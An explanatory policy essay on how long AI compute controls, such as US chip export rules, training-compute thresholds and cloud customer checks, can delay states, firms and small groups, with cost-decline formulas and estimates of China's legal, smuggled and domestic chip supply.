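# Why compute controls buy different amounts of time against states, firms and small groups

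## What are compute controls, and why are they expected to work only for a time?

Compute controls are rules that limit or monitor who obtains or uses large amounts of computing power for artificial intelligence (AI). They mostly target the specialised chips used in AI data centres. The best-known examples are the export restrictions that the United States imposed in October 2022, which prohibited the sale of the most capable AI chips to Chinese organisations. The US government has rewritten those rules several times since, most recently in November 2026. Other controls require developers to report very large computing jobs, or require companies that rent out chips to identify their customers.

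Many researchers who favour compute controls expect them to weaken because the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance keeps falling. A capability that needs a large data centre today will need much less hardware in a few years. Supporters therefore often defend the controls as a way to delay a dangerous capability while governments and companies prepare for it. This plan can be called a "bridge strategy".

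### Compute, training and weights

"Compute" can mean either the hardware, including chips and the data centres around them, or the amount of calculation a job takes, measured in operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens that amount to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, in operations per second, then corresponds to the car's speed. A US executive order of October 2023 used both measures. It required developers to notify the government of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and owners to report computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running continuously at full speed, would take a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations.

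Most current AI models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. During training, computers pass huge amounts of data through the network and adjust the weights to improve its outputs. Many kinds of model improve along a fairly regular curve as compute increases, so developers have kept buying more. The compute used to train leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, according to *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024).

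Running a trained model, called inference, takes far less hardware than training it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts the hardware for one copy of a large model at perhaps a few dozen chips, compared with thousands or tens of thousands for training. Inference still accounts for most AI computing because serving millions of users takes so many copies. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer, and can partly retrain it for a small fraction of the original cost. Someone who could never afford to train a leading model may therefore still use one if its developer publishes the weights or a thief copies them.

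### What makes chips controllable

Besides compute, an AI developer needs data, algorithms and skilled people. Data and algorithms are information, which is hard to take back once it has spread. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects. Two users cannot use the same processing capacity at the same time, and whoever holds a chip can deny everyone else access to it. Inspectors can also count chips and find each model's speed and memory in its specifications.

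Large collections of chips are also conspicuous. According to Sastry and colleagues, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Very few companies can supply such chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia, an American company, had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which only the Dutch company ASML builds. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a country cut off from them cannot quickly find a substitute. A government that can influence these few companies can therefore influence most of the world's supply.

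Compute can still be hard to detect. An owner can put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite photographs of a known data centre don't show what its computers are doing. Developers may also learn to spread one training run over many smaller sites. The largest gap in detection is the trained model itself, which is a file. Sastry and colleagues rate models low for detectability and compute high, so controls on chips are most effective before a model's weights exist.

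### The instruments in use

Export controls on chips require sellers to get a licence before shipping certain processors to certain countries. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls and can tighten or loosen them without new legislation. For example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports to China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. Export controls on chipmaking tools are meant to keep the target country from making its own chips. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) revised them together with the controls on chips.

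A training-compute threshold is the number of operations used in training above which a model's developer takes on extra duties, such as testing and reporting. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25. An American order set one at 10^26, but President Trump revoked the order on taking office. A government can use these thresholds to see who is close to the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day, but the thresholds alone don't delay anyone.

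Cloud customer checks cover companies that cannot buy restricted chips but may be able to rent them over the internet in somebody else's data centre. For years BIS advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In November 2026 BIS (2026) reversed that position, effective 19 November. Under the new test, set out in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company from China or another listed country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is roughly 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch conversion in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), so the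 rule covers rentals far smaller than a frontier training run.

Chip tracking is the newest compute control and, as of early December 2026, still largely a proposal. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the leading method, in which a server at a known location sends a signal to a chip and the chip returns proof of its identity. The delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track their advanced processors. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

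### The bridge strategy as an argument

Set out in order, the case for buying time goes like this:

1. A dangerous capability appears first among those who have the most compute.
2. Controls on compute lengthen the time before others have it too.
3. During that time governments and companies build defences, so that the capability does less harm once it has spread.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how a hypothetical "Capability X" spreads. A model gains this capability once its performance passes some level. As training becomes cheaper, a large investor reaches that level at time 1, a company with a moderate budget at time 2 and an individual at time 3. Pilz et al. argue that how well society copes depends on the time between discovery and spread. The simple version assumes that everyone's spending stays constant,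 that everyone benefits equally from better methods, and that people can use only the models they have trained themselves. They later relax all three assumptions. Rising budgets and trade secrets keep the leaders further ahead than the simple version implies, while a public release of weights can eliminate the wait for everyone else.

The claim that the largest investors will be first to develop a dangerous capability is plausible for general-purpose models but less so for specialised ones. Heim and colleagues point out that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts can, took under 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. A modest laboratory could therefore be the first to build a dangerous specialised model. The argument also depends on the first developer noticing what it has built. Pilz and colleagues warn that without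 rigorous testing, some capabilities may be discovered only after many people have access to them. In that case, much of the delay would pass before anyone knew to use it.

Controls on compute delay an actor only if compute is what the actor lacks. They also have to be hard to evade, and their record on this is poor. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation which found that a billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips had reached China covertly in three months. The "window" is the time between a capability's first appearance and the moment a given class of actor can use it despite the controls. Part of any window would exist without controls, because training is expensive and companies keep their best models private, so only the rest can be credited to the controls.

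In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society knows what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare. She offers this as an alternative to trying to keep dangerous AI out of circulation indefinitely, which she thinks would fail. Her examples of preparation include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and helping the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure. She presents these as a sketch because she is not an expert in biosecurity or cybersecurity.

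The argument depends on effective defences being possible, and some capabilities may favour the attacker so heavily that no defence works. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts protein behaviour very well but still cannot easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. The defences must also arrive in time. Let W be the window, d the time from the capability's first appearance to the decision to build a defence, and L the defence lead time, from that decision until most of those at risk are protected. The defence arrives in time only if d + L ≤ W.

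Toner names two ways to enlarge the buffer. Slowing the spread raises W in that inequality, and better forecasting lowers d, which can even fall below zero if work starts before the capability arrives. When she wrote, OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and she took this as enough warning to say the buffer had begun. She also says the buffer may prove too short, for instance if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

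Estimates of how long compute controls can work differ widely. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era and what has to come*, an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, Heim pointed out that the compute used in training had been doubling every six months, faster than efficiency improvements were reducing the compute needed for a given capability. He thought this added some years but did not settle on a number, mentioning 10, 20 and 30. According to the podcast's summary, it might take a decade or two before a home computer can train what once required a supercomputer. Toner says it often takes only a couple of years before a capability that needed a world-class cluster can run on a gaming chip in a laptop. These estimates are compatible because running a model at home becomes possible much sooner than training one there.

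### States, firms and small groups

Pilz and colleagues sort actors by how much they spend on compute. Spending alone is not enough to judge a control, because a control works through courts, borders and business records, which reach some actors more than others.

| | Money | Legal visibility | Territory | Typical aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | A national budget | Makes its own law; foreign rules reach it mainly through its suppliers | Has land for chip factories and data centres, and can hide them | To have models as good as any rival's |
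| Firm | A compute budget that has to earn a return | A registered company with owners, accounts and contracts | Works under other people's law, and can rent compute abroad | To match or beat competitors' products |
| Small group | Little | Few records, and purchases too small to report | Controls none | Often one particular act |

How long compute controls work depends partly on what an actor wants. A state that wants parity with the best models needs more capability each time those models improve, but a group that wants help with one attack needs only a fixed level. Once that level takes little compute to reach, further progress at the frontier doesn't put it back out of reach. Toner concludes that export controls on chips are useless for stopping someone with eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build clusters of hundreds of thousands.

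Many actors fit more than one class. A private company may have a government behind it that supplies money, electricity or home-made chips. American law deals with this by looking at who owns the company. Under the November 2026 rule, a Singaporean subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Smugglers are harder to classify, because their shell companies are firms on paper but have almost none of a firm's visibility. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that shell companies in third countries import chips legally, relabel them, ship them to China and then disappear.

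Criminal groups protected by a state are also hard to classify. Sastry and colleagues note that criminals and hostile states are difficult to monitor and have less to fear from legal penalties. But protection from arrest does not give a gang a data centre, so a gang that gets nothing else from its hosts must wait for someone else's model weights, like any other small group. If the hosts also supply chips or a stolen model, the gang gets the capability when they do. To estimate how long controls will delay an actor, it therefore makes sense to ask which resource the actor lacks and who could provide it.

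People who talk about "buying time" usually don't say whose access is being delayed. If the same capability reaches states, firms and small groups at about the same time, all the defences have to meet one deadline. If it reaches them months or years apart, a defence that is too late against one class may still be in time against another, and a control that has stopped working on one may be worth keeping for the rest.

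## Why would one control expire at different dates for different actors?

The cost of training a model to a given standard falls every year, and actors with more money can afford it sooner. A control that delays everyone at first will therefore stop delaying the richest actors first. In the model of Pilz and colleagues, a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual reach "Capability X" in turn, and adding a few numbers gives a waiting time for each. These waiting times apply only to actors who train their own models, however, and many actors have a quicker way to get the capability.

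### From money to performance

In the model, an actor spends i dollars on compute. Hardware prices determine how many operations the money buys, and the algorithms of the day determine how well a model performs after that much training. In symbols:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance, p. Performance is something developers can measure directly, such as how accurately a language model predicts the next word. A capability is a practical skill, such as solving programming problems, that the model gains when p passes some level. Performance rises smoothly with compute, but a capability can appear abruptly.

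Both functions improve over time. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing performance per dollar of machine learning processors doubled about every two years. Researchers also find ways to get the same model performance from fewer operations. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, took 44 times fewer operations in 2019 than in 2012. They also observed that hardware and algorithmic gains multiply. If a dollar buys twice as many operations and a model needs a third as many, training costs a sixth as much.

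Pilz and colleagues call the falling cost of a given level of performance the "access effect", because it lets more actors reach that level. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a nearly fourfold fall each year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about threefold a year.

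The same progress also lets a fixed budget buy a better model, which is called the "performance effect". Suppose costs fall by a factor of 4.2 in a year. A model that cost $1 billion now costs about $240 million, so more companies can afford it. But the company that first spent $1 billion can spend it again and get a model that would have cost $4.2 billion a year earlier. Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* illustrates this with an example in which, by the time a mid-sized company reaches Capability X, a large investor has already reached a more dangerous Capability Y.

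### How long an actor has to wait

Suppose the first developer pays C to reach a capability, and the cost of reaching it then falls by a constant factor g each year. After t years the cost is C / g^t. An actor with a training budget of B can afford the capability once the cost has fallen to B, which happens after T years:

T = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

This formula follows from Pilz and colleagues' model if g stays constant, though they don't give it themselves. Here g is the yearly improvement in algorithms multiplied by the yearly improvement in hardware performance per dollar.

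Suppose the first model cost $1 billion and hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, or about a doubling every two years. The table gives the waits for three budgets and two rates of algorithmic progress.

| Training budget | Wait if algorithms improve 3× a year | Wait if algorithms improve 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1.6 years | 1.1 years |
| $1 million | 4.8 years | 3.2 years |
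| $10,000 | 8.0 years | 5.4 years |

The cost and budgets are invented, and the rates are only roughly realistic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites rates of about 1.3 for hardware and 3 for algorithms.

The wait depends on the logarithm of C/B, so every tenfold cut in the budget adds the same amount of time. The three waits are in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5, whatever the value of g. If g is much higher than expected, all three dates come sooner, but in the same order.

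The formula also gives the effect of a control that only makes compute more expensive. If an actor has to pay smugglers or intermediaries twice the normal price, its wait grows by ln(2)/ln(g), whatever its budget. That is about six months at the slower rate in the table and four months at the faster one. Even paying ten times the normal price would add only 1.6 years at the slower rate or 1.1 years at the faster one.

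An actor whose budget grows will be able to afford the falling cost sooner. AI companies' investments rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, according to Pilz and colleagues. At the slower rate of cost decline, the actor with $1 million would wait 3.2 years instead of 4.8 if it doubled its budget every year.

Higher spending by the leaders doesn't change the cost of existing capabilities, but it raises the cost of the next one when it is first developed. Pilz and colleagues report that the largest investors have been doubling their spending on training about every two years. At that pace, and at the slower rate in the table, a follower with a fixed budget falls about three months further behind the frontier each year, though it still reaches each capability eventually.

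Pilz and colleagues add that better methods don't reach everyone at once, because the leading companies have become secretive. OpenAI published GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Several large companies also design their own chips, which probably cost them less to use than the chips they rent to others. If an actor gets every improvement a year late, the same control delays it for a year longer.

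The dates are less precise than the decimals suggest. Pilz and colleagues note that algorithms usually improve through separate innovations rather than at a steady pace, so a cost can stay flat and then drop suddenly. The formula also counts only the final training run, not salaries, data or failed experiments, and it assumes that the actor has people who know how to train a large model. A group with $10,000 may never have them, so its eight years are best taken as a minimum for this route.

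### How fast the cost is falling

Researchers' estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress differ by more than a factor of ten. The most cited estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation in which errors fall as models get larger and train on more data, and a year of algorithmic progress has the same effect as increasing both. They found that the compute needed for a given performance fell close to threefold each year, halving about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about five to 14 months.

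That study covered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Much recent progress has come from post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason step by step.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a broader measure of performance, a single capability scale that combined 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, and covered 179 models. It estimated how capability rises with compute within a family of similar models, and credited the remaining improvement over time to better algorithms. The main result was that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell sixfold each year, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from Epoch AI, the research organisation behind much of this work. The confidence intervals for different model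 families ranged from twofold to 50-fold.

The highest of the main estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group. The paper covers models from 2023 to 2025 and uses a simpler method. For each of several capability levels, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was close to 60-fold.

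The next table applies these rates to the actor with $1 million, keeping the first cost and hardware improvement unchanged.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute | What it covers | Wait with $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 4.8 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | Mostly pre-training | 3.2 years |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | 10× | All training | 2.6 years |
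| MIRI | 16× to 60× | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 2.2 to 1.6 years |

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI distinguishes catch-up progress (how quickly others can reproduce an existing capability with less compute) from frontier progress (how much algorithmic improvements help the leaders advance). Catching up can be faster because followers know the goal is achievable and can train on existing models' outputs. In their main analysis, Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, meaning trained on a stronger model's outputs. MIRI included them, reasoning that developers will normally use existing models to build new ones.

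Distillation can greatly reduce training compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of an earlier model's capabilities for 3 per cent of its training compute. When a window closes depends on catch-up progress, which is probably faster than threefold a year. But distillation helps only actors who can obtain the stronger model's outputs, so g may be higher for some actors than for others.

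Sparse data account for much of the remaining disagreement. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* points out that the 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues depends on how capability rises with compute in just 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama. MIRI's own method is sensitive to unusual models. Its rates for single capability levels ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year. At the level with the highest rate, the series began with xAI's Grok 3, which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with a fraction of the estimated compute. The rate was so high because Grok 3 had used more compute than it needed, not because algorithms had improved that much in a week. When MIRI removed Grok 3 and another suspect model, the average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold.

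Benchmarks can also exaggerate progress because developers may train their models to do well on popular tests. Newer models also use more compute on each answer, so they can reach a given score with less training. A commenter on MIRI's analysis raised both objections and called the method unreliable, but he agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress. He expected the compute needed to match one recent model to fall nearly 13-fold in a year, not far from MIRI's forecast of 20-fold.

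A direct comparison of two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba doesn't require fitting a trend. Qwen3-30B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and performed better with about a tenth of the training compute. One pair can't establish a general rate, but a drop this large shows that the faster estimates are possible.

Epoch AI's essay gives an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. For the actor with $1 million, that range means a wait of between 6.7 and 1.6 years. A government could not schedule a defence around so wide a range, but it could still be fairly confident that the actor with $100 million would have a shorter wait.

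Even the 1 to 3 to 5 ratio depends on better algorithms helping small training runs as much as large ones, which they may not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper that Epoch AI discusses, reports experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10^16. If other innovations follow this pattern, the poorest actors gain least from them and will wait longer than the formula predicts. However, the experiments were tiny by current standards, and the paper extrapolates from them across about five orders of magnitude.

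### Training is only one way to get a capability

An actor can get a capability in three ways, and its window ends on the earliest of three dates:

W = min(T_train, T_access, T_copy)

T_train is the date when the actor can train a suitable model, on its own chips or rented ones. T_access is the date when it can pay to use someone else's model, usually over the internet. T_copy is the date when it can get the weights, because a developer has published them or someone has leaked or stolen them.

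A developer that sells access to a model can still set prices, watch for misuse and cut customers off. T_access therefore arrives only when a seller will serve a given customer for a given purpose, or when the customer can get round the seller's safeguards. A novelist might have access to a model on the day it launches, while a would-be attacker has to wait.

A developer permanently loses control of a model once others copy its weights, as happened when Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023. Neither C nor B affects when this happens. Someone with $10,000 can get published weights on the same day as a company with $100 million, though both need the hardware to run the model.

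Someone who buys access or copies the weights still has to pay to run the model, but this cost is also falling. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* quotes Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year for leading models. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at open models, where competition should distort prices less, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. They attributed about a threefold fall each year to algorithms.

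Some other estimates are much higher. OpenAI has estimated that the cost of a given level of intelligence falls 40-fold a year. Many such estimates use the price per token (a short piece of text), which can mislead because newer models often write far more tokens per answer. The newer Qwen model needed a tenth of its predecessor's training compute but cost more to run on the same tests.

A small group with one task often pays little to run a model. MIRI cites a study in which producing a working software exploit with a language model cost about $24. A state or firm that wants to run millions of copies pays much more and needs far more chips.

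A control on compute extends an actor's window only if it delays the actor's fastest route to the capability, which often isn't training. Suppose that 18 months after Capability X first appears, a developer publishes the weights of a model that has it. The group with $10,000 then waits 18 months, although training its own model would have taken at least eight years. Doubling the price of chips would add six months to the training route but wouldn't change the 18-month wait.

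### When chips are the limit

A state that cannot buy advanced chips has a different problem from a poor actor. It may have far more than $1 billion to spend, so the waiting-time formula would give no wait at all. It runs short of chips, and the useful comparison is between the number of operations the first developer used, F, and the number that the state can perform on its own chips in a reasonable time, K. If its supply of chips stays constant and algorithms improve by a factor of a each year, the wait is:

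T = ln(F/K) / ln(a)

A state with a tenth of the compute it needs would wait 2.1 years if algorithms improved threefold a year and 1.3 years if they improved sixfold. Lower hardware prices wouldn't shorten the wait if nobody would sell to the state. But if the state doubled its chip supply every year, it would wait only 1.3 years even with the slower algorithmic progress. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how many chips the state can make or smuggle.

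The control causes nearly all of this wait, because without it the state could have bought the chips and started training at once. The small group could not have afforded to train the model anyway, so a chip control adds little or nothing to its wait. Chip controls therefore add the most delay for actors with plenty of money and few chips of their own, provided those actors cannot steal or download the weights.

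### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target, which parallel the difference between wanting parity and wanting one particular ability. A policy with a frontier target concerns whoever has the most capable models at the time. For instance, a government may want to know how quickly the leading companies are advancing, or to limit how many actors can compete with them. A policy with a fixed-capability target tries to prevent access to one particular ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid or make smallpox in a garage.

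Keeping a fixed capability out of reach gets harder as that capability gets cheaper. Toner compares the problem to an imaginary world in which the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon keeps shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a large piece of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

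Something similar would happen to a rule based on training compute. Suppose a model needs 10^26 operations to gain a dangerous capability, and a government monitors every training run of that size. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a run of about 10^24 operations will be enough after four years. If they improve sixfold a year, fewer than 10^23 will be enough. The government would have to keep lowering its threshold and monitor more people each time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise concludes that, under a treaty, the amount of compute being monitored has to expand over time or be large from the start.

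If a control aims to keep actors behind the frontier, the government can raise the threshold as the leaders' training runs grow, and the number of developers to watch may stay small. Falling costs help the leaders as well as their followers, so an actor with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep improving its models and still remain behind for as long as that ratio lasts. A control on chips can therefore keep a state behind the frontier long after the state has reached the capabilities that were new when the control began.

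A control can also last longer against small groups than against states. A company that secures its model weights and screens its customers may keep a particular capability from small groups for some time, but these precautions do little to slow a rival state that has the chips to train its own models.

A lead at the frontier also matters more in some fields than in others. Pilz and colleagues point out that software for reading handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s. Once the leaders have so little left to gain, their followers catch up. In direct contests, such as algorithmic trading, a small advantage can still decide who wins. Governments that control chips for military reasons may expect war to work this way, and if so, even a lead of a few months would matter to them.

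Both kinds of target can apply to the same actor. A government may want to keep a rival state behind the frontier and also stop it from using AI to design a particular weapon. Chip controls might achieve the first aim for many years, but they stop serving the second as soon as the rival can train, buy or copy a model good enough to design that weapon, however far ahead the leaders are.

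## How long can controls hold back a great power?

China is the main target of American compute controls. In principle, these controls could keep it from gaining a particular capability, matching the best American models, or running good models for very large numbers of users and tasks. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian article from ServerNews, reports on a study by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, which puts China's leading models about 6.5 months behind America's, although American developers have about 16 times as much compute for training. After four years of chip restrictions, China has far less hardware than the United States but gets new capabilities only months later. How long the hardware shortage lasts depends on where China gets its chips and how soon it can make more.

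### Where China's chips come from

Researchers add up different chips by converting them to "H100-equivalents", based on how many 8-bit operations each performs per second. The unit leaves out memory and software. Nvidia's H20, for example, counts as only 0.15 of an H100, although *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, calls it arguably the better chip for inference. ChinaTalk estimated what Chinese organisations had obtained from each source by about the end of 2025.

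| Source | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Nvidia kept selling chips to China legally by adapting to each new rule. After the October 2022 restrictions, it designed the A800 and H800 for China, with nearly the same arithmetic speed as the banned chips but slower connections between chips. The US government restricted those a year later. Nvidia then sold China about 1.5 million H20s, which are better suited to inference than to training, until the government stopped that trade too in April 2025. The later rules therefore limited training more than inference.

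In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has several times the H20's arithmetic speed. The rules that followed capped sales to China at half the number sold to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 H200s each, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

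Nvidia's sales to China picked up in the autumn, reaching $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family in the quarter to 25 October, but on 17 November its interim chief executive said that shipments had stopped. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) also reports, citing earlier Reuters reporting, that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because at about $25,000 a chip, a typical price for an H100, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sold, or the figure of 600,000 is too high.

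Beijing is blocking the chips to make Chinese companies buy from Chinese chipmakers, and its planning agency approves each purchase separately. If there really are 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, letting them in would add more compute than all the legal imports in ChinaTalk's table. Some of China's present shortage is therefore its own government's choice, and the government could end that part quickly.

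### How many chips smugglers bring in

Smuggled chip sales go unreported, so researchers estimate them indirectly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used two methods. The diversion method starts from indictments and press investigations of chips that went missing from legitimate supply chains in 2024 and 2025, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this total to account for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. It then scaled the result up, assuming that about a quarter of all diversion had become public, with a range from a tenth to four-fifths.

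The resale method multiplies the number of sellers on the black market inside China by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The diversion method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the resale method about 700,000. Combining them gave 660,000, which would be roughly a third of China's total compute.

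Epoch AI compared its result with two earlier estimates, from ChinaTalk and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 only | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

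The overlap between the ranges is weaker support than it looks because both later estimates borrow from the CNAS one. A single case can also change an estimate substantially. When prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips, ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. That case and the allegations about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list, and no court has ruled on most of the claims.

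Customs records can be used to check smuggling estimates without relying on prosecutors or journalists. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the difference as consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. Customs figures can differ for innocent reasons, but this gap is about as large as the largest alleged smuggling schemes.

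Chinese developers also seem to have trained models on chips they could not legally import. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open models. The patterns suggest the models were trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. They can't show whether the developers used smuggled chips or rented chips in another country.

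Smuggling makes chips more expensive and less dependable. According to Epoch AI, resellers may charge one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. A state can afford that, but it has more trouble getting enough chips and keeping them running when Nvidia won't service them.

### Why China can't yet make enough of its own

American officials can't seize chips that China makes, so domestic production will decide how long the controls keep working. ChinaTalk estimates that Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of Chinese-made compute. But in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce only about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one is slower.

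One cause is low yield, meaning that a small share of the manufactured chips work. CNAS put the yield at SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, at 26 per cent in September 2026, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC, according to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. If SMIC matched TSMC's yield and nothing else changed, it would get about three and a half times as many working chips, and Nvidia's lead over Huawei would fall from 25 times to about seven.

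It would also need more memory. AI processors depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Three foreign companies make nearly all of it. Epoch AI regards HBM as the main bottleneck in Huawei's production. According to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, the Chinese memory maker CXMT has begun producing HBM3, which South Korean companies started shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. Heffernan cites a report that CXMT has also begun small-scale production of the next version, HBM3E.

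Lithography is probably the slowest problem to solve. ASML doesn't sell China its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so SMIC uses older ones. These machines can print very fine patterns only by exposing the same layer several times, which takes longer and creates more chances for error. China's own toolmakers are further behind. A less advanced machine that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment announced in 2023 has never gone into use, according to Heffernan.

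In December 2025, Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The machine could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government aimed to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took almost two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial production, although a team copying a known design should need less time.

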